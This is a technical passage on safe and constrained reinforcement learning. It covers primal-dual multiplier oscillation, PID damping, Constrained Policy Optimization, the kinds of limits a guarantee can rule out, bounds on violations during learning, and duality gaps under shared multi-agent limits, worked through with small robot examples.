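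If only the average matters, the designer can get around the oscillation simply by storing the policies from every round and drawing one at random at the start of each episode. Many guarantees for primal-dual methods apply to such a mixture, or to the average performance of past policies. Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs*, object that these averages hide the oscillation, which is a serious drawback in safety-critical systems. Storing thousands of neural networks would also be awkward.

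### Damping the multiplier

Stooke and colleagues explain the oscillation with ideas from control engineering. The multiplier is a running total of past excess cost, and a correction based on such a total, called integral control, tends to react late. Suppose that the robot no longer jumps to the best action but changes p by 0.1 × (2 − λ) each round. The multiplier climbs as long as p is above 0.25, so it peaks when p has come back down to that limit, a quarter of a cycle after p itself peaked. The high multiplier then pushes p well below 0.25, the multiplier falls, and the swing starts again in the other direction. With a step size of 1, small swings repeat about every 20 rounds and never die out. Stooke and colleagues found the same quarter-cycle lag between cost and multiplier when training a simulated four-legged robot.

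They replace the running total with a PID rule, for proportional, integral and derivative control:

$$\lambda=\max\big(0,\;K_P\,\Delta+K_I\,I+K_D\,\partial\big)$$

Here Δ is the current cost minus the limit, I is the running total of Δ, which the algorithm never lets fall below zero, and ∂ is the rise in cost since the last round, counted as zero if the cost fell. Each K sets the strength of its term. The proportional term makes the multiplier fall as soon as the cost starts to fall. In the example, a proportional term with K_P = 1 halves the swings about every 13 rounds. The derivative term raises the multiplier while the cost is rising, even if the cost is still under the limit, so it can prevent an overshoot that the other two terms would only correct. The integral term is still needed, because without it a steady violation could remain at the end of training.

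Damping only works if the policy changes gradually. If the robot jumps to the best action every round, as in the table, no rule for the multiplier can make it take the fast action a quarter of the time within one round. Stooke and colleagues derive the damping for a smooth problem in continuous time with an exact constraint, and leave a more rigorous analysis to later work. They chose the strengths by hand. A large K_I on its own also suppressed the oscillation in their experiments, but the multiplier then jumped between extremes and the return fell.

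The right strengths also depend on the units of the reward. If the rewards in the example were ten times larger, the multiplier would have to reach 20 instead of 2, and the same settings would take ten times as long to get there. Stooke and colleagues correct for this by rescaling the cost gradient, the direction in which the policy's cost rises fastest, to the same length as the reward gradient. In their tests, learning then looked nearly the same when they multiplied the rewards by 0.1 or 10.

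Cheng, Yuan and colleagues (2026) report in *How Does the Lagrangian Guide Safe Reinforcement Learning through Diffusion Models?* that primal-dual training is still often unstable. They mostly blame poor cost estimates early in training, which push the policy in the wrong direction and make the multiplier swing. Their remedy is the augmented Lagrangian, a classical method that adds a term based on the square of the excess cost. In the two-action example, the plain Lagrangian is flat in p at a multiplier of 2. With the squared term applied to the policy's average cost, it has a single best point at p = 0.25, which is the right policy.

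Their method instead applies the square to the predicted cost of each action, and they state that this leaves the optimal policy unchanged. That doesn't hold in the two-action example. Neither action costs exactly 0.25, and the fast action's cost is further from that value, so at a multiplier of 2 the squared term makes the safe action strictly better. The method may still work well as a practical stabiliser, especially for robots with continuous actions, but the claim that it preserves the optimal policy needs stronger conditions.

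### Making the last policy converge

Another group of methods changes the problem slightly so that the last policy converges, not only the average. Ding and colleagues add two terms to the Lagrangian, each multiplied by a small number τ. One rewards the policy for randomising, and the other pulls the multiplier towards zero. With these terms, there is exactly one balance point between policy and multiplier, and the loop moves towards it using the same constant step size for both.

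This damping biases the result. In the two-action example, the new balance point satisfies p = 0.25 + τλ, so the final policy exceeds the limit of 0.25. The robot takes the fast action about 45% of the time with τ = 0.1 and about 27% with τ = 0.01. A smaller τ reduces the bias but also damps the swings less. The designer can compensate by training on a stricter limit. At τ = 0.01, a limit of 0.22 gives p ≈ 0.24, which meets the real limit. Ding and colleagues note that such a margin can remove the last policy's violation altogether.

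Their proof again assumes that some policy meets the limit with room to spare. The best multiplier is then at most the return given up by moving to that safer policy, divided by the room it leaves. In the example, the safe action gives up 0.5 of reward and leaves 0.25 of room, so the cap is 2, which is also the multiplier the problem needs. The basic method also uses exact values for each action. A version for large problems, where the agent has to approximate these values, converges only up to the approximation error. *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (2024) proves that the last policy converges for any number of constraints, but also with exact values, which in practice requires knowing the environment or having a very good model of it.

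Optimistic methods avoid the bias. They step along the latest gradient plus its change since the previous one, as if the trend would continue. For the multiplier, this is a proportional-integral rule whose two terms have equal weight, so it damps the swings for much the same reason as PID control. Ding and colleagues prove that their optimistic method converges to an optimal policy at a linear rate, meaning the error shrinks by at least a fixed factor per round, although the factor depends on the problem. *ReLOAD* gives a similar guarantee for step sizes below one half. Its experiments also confirm the point about fixed multipliers, since an agent trained on the optimal multiplier alone did worse than one that learned the policy and the multiplier together.

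### Keeping the multiplier after training

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues accept the oscillation and use it. They consider a robot that must spend at least a third of its time at each of two sites and as much of the rest as possible at its base. It must pass through the base to get from one site to the other. At every place, the best policy chooses between the two available moves with equal probability, so the robot spends a third of its time at each. No fixed rewards for the three places make the robot learn this policy. If the reward is lower at the sites than at the base, the robot spends half its time at the base and has too little left for the sites. If the reward is higher at a site, the robot stays there permanently. If all three rewards are equal, every policy earns the same total.

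Their solution is to give the policy the multiplier as an extra input, as if it were part of the state. During training, the agent learns the best behaviour for a whole range of multipliers. After training, the policy is fixed, but every few steps the robot compares what it has collected with the requirements and updates the multiplier. They prove that the robot then meets its requirements in the long run with probability one. Its average reward falls short of the best by at most ηB²/2, where B is the largest possible distance between a single step's cost and the limit. In the two-action example with a step size of 1, the bound is 0.28, although the cycle's actual shortfall is zero.

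The guarantee depends on some policy meeting the requirements with some margin, on the costs being bounded, and on the totals the robot measures between updates being unbiased estimates of its long-run averages. The trained policy must also be the best one for each multiplier it is given. Someone has to measure the cost for as long as the robot is in use, which is easy for battery power but harder for near-collisions.

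For the two-action robot, this method means carrying out the steps in the table during deployment. The robot takes the fast action in one round out of four, and each time incurs four times the permitted cost. Since the multiplier starts at zero, every new deployment also begins with three rounds over the limit. This is acceptable for a robot that divides its time between sites, but much less so if each unit of cost is an injury.

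Other methods put a running total of the cost into the state in place of the multiplier. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) contrasts two versions. The earlier one, by Sootla and colleagues, is meant to keep the agent within the limit with probability one, so it imposes an infinite penalty once the agent has used up its allowance. The newer one uses a bounded penalty, which suits an average limit and makes it possible to prove how much reward and safety the agent loses while it learns.

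### Constrained Policy Optimization

Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) designed *Constrained Policy Optimization* (CPO) to keep the policy within the limit throughout training, not only at the end. Before each update, CPO predicts the cost of nearby policies and picks the best one that it expects to stay within the limit, rather than relying on a multiplier that drifts from round to round.

The prediction uses data from the current policy, π_k. The cost advantage A_c(s,a) is the extra future cost the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s once and otherwise behaves as usual. The reward advantage A_r is the same quantity for reward. CPO then solves

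$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}\big[A_r(s,a)\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_c(\pi_k)+\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\big[A_c(s,a)\big]\le d,\qquad \bar D_{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_k)\le\delta$$

The averages run over the states that the current policy visits and the actions that the new policy would take there, so the prediction is less reliable if the new policy visits different states. A delivery robot that becomes bolder, for example, will spend more time in the waiting room, where the old policy rarely went and so collected little data about the risks. The last condition therefore keeps the new policy close to the old one. It limits the average KL divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, to at most a small number δ. The policies that satisfy this condition form the trust region.

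Even this problem is too hard to solve exactly for a large neural network, so CPO approximates the reward and the cost as linear functions of the change in the network's parameters, and the KL divergence as a quadratic function. With a single constraint, the approximate problem has a closed-form solution. The calculation uses multipliers, which CPO computes from scratch at each update, whereas the primal-dual loop carries its multiplier over from earlier rounds. CPO then checks the proposed step on the collected data and shortens it until the estimated cost and divergence are acceptable.

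Sometimes no policy in the trust region meets the limit, for example after a bad update. CPO then takes a recovery step that lowers the cost as far as the trust region allows, regardless of the effect on reward.

The two-action robot shows both cases. Let δ = 0.01. If the robot starts at p = 0.2, it is within the limit. The trust region would let p rise to about 0.257, but the cost constraint stops it at 0.25. The robot reaches the best policy in one update and stays there, and CPO computes a multiplier of 2 for that update. If the robot starts at p = 0.5, it can't meet the limit in one update. Three recovery steps bring p down to about 0.43, 0.36 and 0.29, and the fourth update reaches 0.25. The robot is over the limit until the fourth update, but p doesn't overshoot or cycle.

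This example flatters the algorithm because it has only one state, so the data never come from the wrong places. For the general case, Achiam and colleagues prove a bound on the cost after each update:

$$J_c(\pi_{k+1})\;\le\; d+\frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

Here ε is the largest absolute expected cost advantage of the new policy in any state. The bound shows what the violation depends on, but it is very loose for typical values. For γ = 0.99, δ = 0.01 and ε = 0.1, the permitted excess is about 140. If each step costs at most 1, the total discounted cost of any policy is at most 100, so the bound does not rule out any violation. Reducing the excess to 1 with the same ε would require δ ≈ 5 × 10⁻⁷, which would make the learning steps extremely small. Achiam and colleagues also give a stricter update that never breaks the limit in theory if the first policy is within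 it, but they set it aside because its steps would be too small in practice.

The bound also applies only if each update solves the stated problem exactly. In practice, the algorithm uses linear approximations, estimates every quantity from a limited number of episodes and takes recovery steps when an update cannot meet the limit, and the proof covers none of these. The paper's abstract accordingly describes "near-constraint satisfaction at each iteration", although its comparison with earlier work claims that the method guarantees constraint satisfaction throughout training. Both versions appear in recent summaries. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) describes CPO as bounding the worst-case violation at each update, which the proof supports, while *CSPO* describes its step as enforcing feasibility at each iteration, which the proof does not support.

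Achiam and colleagues recommend a safety margin for this reason. In most of their experiments, they increased the cost by a learned estimate of the probability that the robot would soon enter an unsafe state. CPO then kept this larger cost within the limit, which almost made up for the approximation errors. Achiam later returned to multipliers. In his thesis, *Exploration and Safety in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), he recounts that the Safety Gym tasks exposed the limits of CPO, and that the PID rule, a small change to the ordinary primal-dual loop, made training on them much more stable.

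## Theory of guarantees: what a limit rules out and how much violation learning needs

Even if every policy that an algorithm runs meets an average limit, single episodes can go badly wrong. Suppose the delivery robot works in episodes of 1,000 steps, each step costs at most 1, and the average cost per episode must be at most 25. One policy that meets this limit has a cost of 25 in every episode. Another usually has no cost, but in one episode out of 40, chosen at random, it has a cost of 1 at every step, or 1,000 in total.

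Markov's inequality gives the most that an average limit can guarantee about single episodes. If the cost C of an episode is never negative and its average is at most d, then for any amount a

$$P(C\ge a)\;\le\;\frac{d}{a}$$

With d = 25, the chance of a cost of 1,000 is at most 2.5%. The second policy reaches this value, so no tighter bound is possible. The chance of a cost of 50 can be as high as 50%, and for costs of 25 or less the inequality gives no information.

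An algorithm that maximises return may well select the second policy. Suppose a fully careful robot has a return of 0, a robot with a steady cost of 25 has a return of 10, and a reckless robot with a cost of 1,000 has a return of 500. Being reckless in one episode out of 40 and careful in the others gives an average return of 12.5, which is higher than the steady robot's 10. *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization* warns that optimal policies can mix rare catastrophic behaviour with excessive caution the rest of the time.

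The average also covers starting states. If one run in 40 starts at the emergency entrance, the robot can have a cost of 1,000 in each of those runs and still meet the limit, so the harm may fall on the same people each time.

### Tail, probability and every-step limits

A tail limit restricts the average cost of the worst episodes. For a level β, such as 0.95, the value at risk is the smallest amount that the cost stays within with probability at least β. The conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average cost in the worst 1 − β of episodes. Tabas, Zamzam and Zhang (2022), in *Interpreting Primal-Dual Algorithms for Constrained Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, use a formula for it by Rockafellar and Uryasev:

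$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\beta(C)=\min_{\alpha}\Big\{\alpha+\frac{1}{1-\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(C-\alpha)_+\big]\Big\}$$

Here (x)₊ means x if x is positive and zero otherwise. A limit of d on the CVaR is stricter than the same limit on the average. For any amount a above d, the chance that the cost reaches a is at most (1 − β)d/a, instead of d/a. With β = 0.95, the robot's cost can reach 1,000 in at most one episode in 800, instead of one in 40.

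In the survey by Wachi and colleagues, a probability limit takes this form, where ξ is a small number:

$$P\big(s_t\in S_{\text{unsafe}}\ \text{for some step } t\big)\;\le\;\xi$$

They write that most earlier work does not solve this problem directly. A common substitute requires the expected number of unsafe steps to be at most ξ. This is enough to keep the chance of any unsafe step at or below ξ, because that chance never exceeds the expected number, but it can be much too strict. For example, a robot that enters an unsafe area in 4% of its runs and stays there for ten steps each time meets a probability limit of 5%. However, its expected number of unsafe steps is 0.4, eight times the 0.05 that the substitute allows.

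Limits at every step come in two versions, one for the expected cost and one that must hold with probability one:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[c(s_t,a_t)\big]\le\xi_t\ \text{ for all } t\qquad\text{or}\qquad P\big(c(s_t,a_t)\le\xi_t\big)=1\ \text{ for all } t$$

A limit on the expected cost at each step can still allow rare episodes with a very high cost. The policy that has a cost of 1,000 in one episode out of 40 has an expected cost of 0.025 at each step, so it meets a limit of 0.025. Requiring the limit to hold with probability one rules this policy out.

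| Quantity under the limit | Cost of 25 in every episode | Cost of 1,000 in one episode out of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost | 25 | 25 |
| Average cost of the worst 5% of episodes | 25 | 500 |
| Chance that the cost exceeds 25 | 0 | 2.5% |
| Average cost above 25 | 0 | 24.4 |
| Chance of any unsafe step | 100% | 2.5% |

The last row reverses the ranking. A hospital whose only limit was a 5% chance of an unsafe step would accept the robot with rare disasters and reject the steady one, because a probability limit does not depend on how bad an unsafe episode is.

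Wachi and colleagues also show that a hard limit on the total cost of an episode is equivalent to a hard limit at every step, with a threshold equal to the allowance the robot has left. They use the same argument to turn a limit on average total cost into a limit on expected cost at every step, but those thresholds depend on the policy, although the designer is supposed to fix them in advance. For example, a limit of 1 on average total cost over two steps allows expected costs of 1 then 0, and also of 0 then 1. Any fixed pair of thresholds that allows both also allows 1 then 1, which breaks the original limit.

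### One formula for many limits

The framework of Kadota, Kurano and Yasuda, which applies a utility function to the total of an episode, covers most of these limits at once. *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization* writes it as

$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}\big[f(G)\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad\mathbb{E}\big[g(G)\big]\le 0$$

where G contains the total reward and the total cost of an episode. If g is the cost minus d, this is the average limit. If g is 1 for episodes with a cost above d and 0 for all others, minus a small number δ, it is a probability limit. If g is (C − d)₊ minus a small tolerance, it limits the average excess. A tail limit fits too, once the designer has fixed α in the formula for CVaR.

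Because the best action can then depend on the history, *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization* adds a running total, called the stock, to the state:

$$Z_{t+1}=\frac{Z_t+c_t}{\gamma}$$

If the stock starts at minus the budget, it equals the remaining allowance of Wachi and colleagues with the sign reversed. The policy then needs no memory beyond the stock if the utility function has a bounded slope and scales regularly when its input is multiplied. The excess cost meets both conditions, but a probability limit does not because its function jumps from 0 to 1 at the budget. A designer can also change the budget after training, since it enters only through the starting stock.

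### Discounting and the chance of an unsafe state

Most primal-dual methods limit a discounted sum, which guarantees even less. With γ = 0.99, a robot that has no collisions for 500 steps and then one at each of the next 500 steps has a discounted cost of about 0.65, so it meets a limit of one.

Tabas and colleagues studied what such a limit implies about the chance of an unsafe state. Their setting has several agents with separate rewards and a shared safety requirement, such as buildings on one power network that must together keep the voltage within range. The designer chooses a function C(x) that is positive in unsafe states and zero or negative in safe ones, and the agents receive a penalty equal to the multiplier times C(x). This keeps the discounted average of C(x) at or below zero but does not limit the chance of an unsafe state. Markov's inequality cannot supply such a limit, because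 C(x) can be negative. For example, if C(x) is the voltage minus its maximum, and the voltage is 1 volt too high 99% of the time and 99 volts below the maximum the other 1%, the average of C(x) is zero.

Their solution is to change the penalty and keep the algorithm. If the penalty is 1 whenever C(x) ≥ α and 0 otherwise, minus δ, the constraint becomes

$$P\big(C(x)\ge\alpha\big)\le\delta$$

If the constrained function is (C(x) − α)₊ − δ, the constraint guarantees that the CVaR of C(x) at level β is at most α + δ/(1 − β). For example, with α = 0.1, δ = 0.01 and β = 0.9, C(x) averages at most 0.2 over the worst 10% of states.

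These guarantees concern a random state x, drawn with more weight on early steps than late ones, so Tabas and colleagues call them near-term. With γ = 0.99, the first 100 steps carry 63% of the weight and all steps from 300 onwards carry 4.9%. A policy could therefore meet a 5% limit while being unsafe at every step from step 300 onwards. The guarantees also limit the share of time spent in unsafe states rather than the share of episodes that contain one, so a policy can meet them and still enter an unsafe state in every episode.

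They tested the new penalties on two simulated agents whose targets lay outside the safe region, with five training runs per variant. The modified penalty enforced a probability limit best. With a tail limit, the original penalty led to lower risk than necessary and a lower return. A limit on the average can therefore be too strict as well as too loose, though one small environment is weak evidence of how often either happens.

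### How violations add up during learning

All these limits describe a single fixed policy, but a learning agent runs a different policy in almost every episode and does not know at first which ones meet the limit. If π_k is its policy in episode k, the signed and excess-only totals over K episodes are:

$$\text{signed: }\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(J_c(\pi_k)-d\big)\qquad\qquad\text{excess-only: }\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(J_c(\pi_k)-d\big)_+$$

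Safe episodes cancel unsafe ones only in the signed total, as they did for the oscillating two-action robot. Both totals use expected costs, so an episode with a cost of 1,000 adds nothing to either if the policy that produced it meets the limit on average.

The main bounds differ in what the agent knows at the start. In the table, a strictly safe policy has an expected cost below the limit by some margin.

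| What the agent knows at the start | Total | Bound over K episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Some policy meets the limit | Excess-only | Grows as √K |
| Some policy is strictly safe, and its cost | Signed | Constant |
| Some policy is strictly safe | Excess-only | Constant |
| A particular strictly safe policy | Excess-only | Zero |

All four bounds hold with high probability, and they assume finitely many states and actions and episodes of fixed length.

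The √K bound comes from *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs* (Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta, 2020). The agent explores optimistically. It keeps a confidence interval for every unknown quantity and plans as if the most favourable values were true, so it tries actions that might turn out to be good. For costs, the most favourable value is the lower end of the interval, which leads the agent to underestimate costs and violate the limit.

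Suppose the two-action robot's fast action has an expected cost of 0.5 and the limit is 0.25. The robot should then take that action half the time. If its interval for the cost runs from 0.4 to 0.6, the optimistic robot plans with 0.4 and takes the action 62.5% of the time, so its true expected cost is 0.31. If the interval is half as wide, the expected cost falls to 0.28. Halving the interval takes about four times as much data, so the excess in episode k shrinks roughly as 1/√k and the total grows roughly as √K. With four times as many episodes, the bound on total violation doubles, so the bound per episode halves. The bound on regret, the reward lost compared with the best policy within the limit, grows at the same rate as the bound on total violation.

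This method has to solve a large linear programme before every episode. Efroni and colleagues also analysed methods that use multipliers, which need less computation and are closer to what practitioners use, but they could bound only the signed total for these methods. They left open whether a stronger bound was possible. *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* later proved that a primal-dual method can keep the excess-only total growing more slowly than the number of episodes.

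### Starting from a known safe policy

*Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) showed that an agent can avoid all violations if it starts with a strictly safe policy and knows that policy's cost. The agent stays optimistic about rewards but plans with the upper end of its interval for costs. In the example, it would plan with a cost of 0.6 and take the fast action about 42% of the time, giving a true expected cost of 0.21.

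At first, the algorithm's cost estimates are so uncertain that no policy looks safe, not even the one it was given. It therefore runs the given policy until the pessimistic estimate of that policy's cost has fallen to halfway between the true cost and the limit. From then on, it picks the policy with the highest optimistic reward estimate among those whose pessimistic cost estimates are within the limit. More policies qualify as data come in. Regret still grows as √K, but it is larger if the given policy's cost is close to the limit.

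The first phase can be very long. For a tiny problem with 10 states, 4 actions, 10 steps per episode and one unit of cost to spare, the bound on its length is about 40 million episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms. Real training might need far fewer, but the theorem does not guarantee that.

"Zero violation" also has a narrower meaning here than a reader might expect. The algorithm in *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* makes this visible in its very first episode, when it has no data. It tosses a biased coin and runs either the known safe policy or a policy that acts completely at random. If the safe policy has an expected cost of 5, the limit is 25 and the worst possible cost is 1,000, it chooses the random policy with a probability of about 2%:

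$$0.98\times 5+0.02\times 1000\approx 25$$

The expected cost is within the limit whatever the random policy does, so this doesn't count as a violation. But about one time in 50 the robot acts at random for the whole episode, possibly with a cost of 1,000. The room below an average limit makes safe exploration possible, and the algorithm uses it for occasional episodes that may be very unsafe. The paper's guarantee for limits at each step is also about expected cost, so it permits the same kind of risk.

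The agent does not need to know the cost of its safe policy beforehand, since it can measure that cost by running the policy. *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* bounds the number of episodes this takes. With the numbers above, a million training episodes and a 5% chance of failure, the bound is about 364,000 episodes. The robot is safe on average throughout these episodes, but it learns only the cost of the safe policy it already had.

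### Finding a safe policy first

Liu and colleagues also considered an agent that knows the cost of a strictly safe policy but not the policy itself. Their second algorithm uses a multiplier and tightens the limit by a safety margin that shrinks roughly as 1/√k, where k is the episode number. Summed over all K episodes, this margin grows at the same rate as the violations caused by estimation errors and cancels them, so the total violation stays below a constant that does not depend on K.

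The bound is on the signed total of violations, and the proof depends on episodes below the limit offsetting those above it. The agent may therefore break the limit in many early episodes and make up for them by staying below it later, which is acceptable for energy use but not for near-collisions.

*Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* gives a newer result that removes the cancellation. The agent needs to know that a strictly safe policy exists, but not what that policy is or what its cost is. In an initial estimation phase, the agent ignores the reward and learns only to reduce cost. If there are several limits, a second learner keeps shifting weight to the one with the least slack.

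In each episode the agent records its margin, which is the limit minus the observed cost. If some policy has an average margin of ϱ, the agent's total margin after t episodes should be about ϱt, less a learning error that grows only as √t. The term ϱt overtakes this error after a number of episodes proportional to 1/ϱ². The agent then stops and builds a safe policy, which picks one of the policies run so far at random and follows it for a whole episode. Some of those policies may break the limit, but the average cost of the mixture is comfortably below it. From then on, the agent uses this mixture as its known safe policy, and with high probability every later policy meets the limit.

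All violations thus fall in the estimation phase, and training for longer adds none. For the tiny problem above, again ignoring constants and logarithms, this phase could last 4 million episodes, with a total violation of up to 40 million. The √K bound of Efroni and colleagues for the same problem stays below that total until about 40 million episodes. Judging by the bounds, the newer result is therefore the better guarantee only for very long training. Its more practical advantage is that the designer knows when the dangerous phase ends and could run that phase in a simulator or an empty building.

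### Why zero violation needs prior knowledge

Liu and colleagues write only that an agent without a known safe policy "may not be able to guarantee" zero violation. An example with two hospitals shows that it can't. In each hospital, the robot must choose between a left and a right door, and the limit on expected cost is 0.25. In one hospital the left door has a cost of 1 and the right door a cost of 0, and in the other the costs are reversed. A robot that doesn't know which hospital it is in must have the same probability p of choosing the left door first in both. Its expected cost is p in one and 1 − p in the other, so it is at least 0.5 in one of them. Any algorithm therefore exceeds the limit on its first choice in at least one hospital. Knowing that one door has zero cost doesn't help unless the robot also knows which one.

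A known safe policy solves the problem only if its expected cost is below the limit. A robot whose known policy has an expected cost exactly at the limit of 25 can run it forever without a violation, but without other information it can't try anything else, because any untested action might have a higher cost. *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* suggests using a cautious rule-based controller as the known policy, such as one that keeps a self-driving car slow and far from other vehicles.

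Efroni and colleagues describe an algorithm by Zheng and Ratliff that keeps within its limits throughout training when the agent already knows the transition probabilities and has to learn only the rewards and costs. The algorithm still needs a safe policy to start from. Efroni and colleagues also note that related methods, which must never do worse than a given baseline policy, tend to be too cautious to perform well in practice.

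Past data are another source of knowledge, and an agent that learns only from them can't cause violations during training, as Wachi and colleagues point out. But someone had to collect the data, and the agent's first run in the hospital is safe only if the data cover the situations it meets there.

Guarantees that cover training are much more common for hard limits at every step than for average limits. In the table by Wachi and colleagues, nine of the ten algorithms for hard limits have one, compared with one of the 18 that learn by interaction under an average limit. Hard limits are still no easier to learn from nothing, because in the example of the two hospitals any chance of choosing the wrong door would break a hard limit. These algorithms therefore have to start with information about which single actions are safe, such as a model of how the robot moves or an assumption that similar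 states have similar costs. If that information is wrong, the guarantee no longer holds.

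## Theory for several agents: shared limits, equilibria and the duality gap

The duality gap is zero for one agent because it can mix policies. A team can mix joint policies only if all its members switch at the same moment. Agents that randomise independently can't do this, which causes most of the extra difficulty of shared limits.

### Equilibria under a shared limit

To define the generalised Nash equilibrium exactly, let V_i(π) be the expected return of agent i under the joint policy π, J_c(π) the expected cost that all agents share, and d the limit. A joint policy π* is a generalised Nash equilibrium if J_c(π*) ≤ d and, for every agent i,

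$$V_i(\pi_i,\pi^*_{-i})\;\le\;V_i(\pi^*)\quad\text{for every }\pi_i\text{ with }J_c(\pi_i,\pi^*_{-i})\le d$$

In an ε-equilibrium, no agent can gain more than ε by such a change. The equilibrium is called "generalised" because the condition on the right makes the set of policies each agent can choose from depend on what the others do, whereas in an ordinary Nash equilibrium that set is fixed.

Alatur and colleagues describe constrained Markov games as generally intractable and study a smaller class, constrained Markov potential games. In a potential game there is one function Φ that tracks every agent's incentives. Whenever a single agent changes its policy, its return changes by exactly as much as Φ does:

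$$V_i(\pi_i',\pi_{-i})-V_i(\pi_i,\pi_{-i})=\Phi(\pi_i',\pi_{-i})-\Phi(\pi_i,\pi_{-i})$$

A team with a shared reward is a potential game in which Φ is the team's return. Some games with separate rewards, such as models of traffic congestion, are also potential games.

Alatur and colleagues prove that a joint policy maximising Φ within the limits is a generalised Nash equilibrium. If some agent could gain by a permitted change, that change would also raise Φ, so Φ would not have been at its maximum. This doesn't give the agents a practical method, because they usually don't know Φ. Other equilibria can also have a much lower Φ.

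### A game with two agents

Alatur and colleagues use a very small game to show that multipliers can fail. Two agents each choose action 1 or action 2, once per episode, and share the reward:

| | Second agent plays 1 | Second agent plays 2 |
|---|---|---|
| First agent plays 1 | reward 3, cost 0 | reward 2, cost 0 |
| First agent plays 2 | reward 2, cost 0 | reward 4, cost 1 |

The limit on average cost is 0.5. If the agents play 2 independently with probabilities p and q, the average reward R and average cost C are

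$$R=3-p-q+3pq,\qquad C=pq$$

For a fixed q, the reward is linear in p, so the first agent always does best at one end of its permitted range, and the same is true of the second agent for a fixed p. The best joint policy therefore either involves no randomising or has an average cost of exactly 0.5. Without randomising, the agents can earn at most 3 within the limit. With pq = 0.5, the reward is 4.5 − (p + q). Two positive numbers with a fixed product have the smallest sum when they are equal, so the best choice is p = q = √0.5 ≈ 0.71, which gives a reward of about 3.09.

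Now put a multiplier λ on the cost. The Lagrangian is

$$L=3-p-q+3pq-\lambda\,(pq-0.5)$$

This is also linear in p and in q separately, so some deterministic policy maximises it. It equals 3 + 0.5λ if both agents play action 1, 4 − 0.5λ if both play action 2, and 2 + 0.5λ if they play different actions. The last value is always below the first, so the upper bound is the larger of the first two. This bound is lowest at λ = 1, where it equals 3.5. The duality gap is therefore about 0.41.

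At λ = 1, two joint policies reach the maximum score. If both agents play 1, they are within the limit but earn only 3. If both play 2, they earn 4 at twice the permitted cost. The best independent policy scores 3.09 at this multiplier, well below both. In the one-agent example, the right policy at least tied for the maximum at the right multiplier, but in this game no multiplier makes it a maximum. The same problem arose in a grid world where Alatur and colleagues set a limit of 0.1 expected collisions, and one solution of the dual problem had a collision in every episode.

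Shared randomness closes the gap. If the agents see the same coin flip and both play action 1 on heads and action 2 on tails, their average reward is 3.5 and their average cost is 0.5. The table compares the main options.

| Joint policy | Average reward | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| Both always play 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Each plays 2 half the time, separate coins | 2.75 | 0.25 |
| One always plays 2, the other half the time | 3 | 0.5 |
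| Each plays 2 about 71% of the time, independently | 3.09 | 0.5 |
| Both follow one shared coin | 3.5 | 0.5 |
| Both always play 2 | 4 | 1 |

### Which agent holds back

The policy with p = q ≈ 0.71 is one of infinitely many equilibria. If the second agent plays 2 with probability q of at least 0.5, the first agent's reward rises by 3q − 1 for each unit of p. This rate is at least 0.5, so the first agent raises p until it reaches the limit at p = 0.5/q. The same holds for the second agent, so every pair of probabilities between 0.5 and 1 whose product is 0.5 is an equilibrium. At the extremes, one agent always plays 2 and the other does so half the time.

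As at the hospital crossing, the limit doesn't determine which agent has to hold back. This matters little in this game because the agents share the reward, which only varies between 3 and 3.09. If each agent also earned a separate reward for playing 2, they would disagree about which equilibrium to choose, and the definition wouldn't settle it.

Two equilibria lie outside this range. In one, both agents always play 1, since an agent that switches alone lowers the reward from 3 to 2. The other is p = q = 1/3, where the reward is only 2.67 and neither agent can change it by acting alone.

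The agents' Lagrange multipliers explain the range of equilibria. An agent's multiplier is the reward it would gain per unit of extra cost if the limit allowed it, which is 3 − 1/q for the first agent and 3 − 1/p for the second. With p = 1 and q = 0.5, the multipliers are 1 and 2, so the second agent would gain more reward from any extra allowance. The multipliers are equal only at p = q, where both are about 1.59. Using a single multiplier for the whole team would therefore select the best independent policy.

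But with a Lagrange multiplier of 1.59, that policy is only a stationary point of the Lagrangian, where small changes by one agent make no difference, and not a maximum. The Lagrangian is 3.09 there and 3.79 when both agents play 1, so an algorithm that looks for the maximum moves away from that policy. In principle, the augmented Lagrangian can fix this, because a large enough weight on the square of the team's average excess makes the best independent policy the maximum, although the agents still have to find it.

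### What the gap measures

*On the Duality Gap of Constrained Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Huang and Zhou, 2024) gives the general rule for teams with a shared reward. For any fixed multiplier, the team faces a problem without limits, which always has an optimal joint policy that doesn't randomise. Agents following such a policy have no random choices to coordinate, so shared randomness doesn't improve the optimum for that multiplier. The lowest upper bound across all multipliers is therefore the same for teams with and without shared randomness.

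A team with shared randomness can act as a single agent whose actions are joint actions. Its duality gap is zero, so the lowest ceiling equals the best return it can achieve. It follows that

$$\text{duality gap}=\text{best return with shared randomness}-\text{best return with independent randomness}$$

In the two-agent game the gap is 3.5 − 3.09 = 0.41. Chen and colleagues state that the gap is positive exactly when no optimal joint policy is a product policy.

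Some shared limits pass this test. When the hospital crossing has a 10% limit on collisions and a reward for every attempt to cross, the best joint policy is for one robot always to go and the other to go one time in ten. Only one robot randomises, so the robots don't need to coordinate their random choices and the gap is zero. The cost is coupled in both examples, so coupling alone does not produce a gap.

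The gap can also be large. In a game adapted from Chen and colleagues, two hospital robots have to carry a bed together, and each chooses between ward A and ward B. They deliver the bed only if they choose the same ward, and each ward must get it in at least one run out of 16. With shared randomness, the robots can agree every time and send one bed in 16 to ward A. If they choose independently, the best they can do is to each choose ward A one time in four, or equivalently ward B. In the first case, both go to A in 1 run out of 16 and both go to B in 9, so they lose the other 6 deliveries, or 37.5%.

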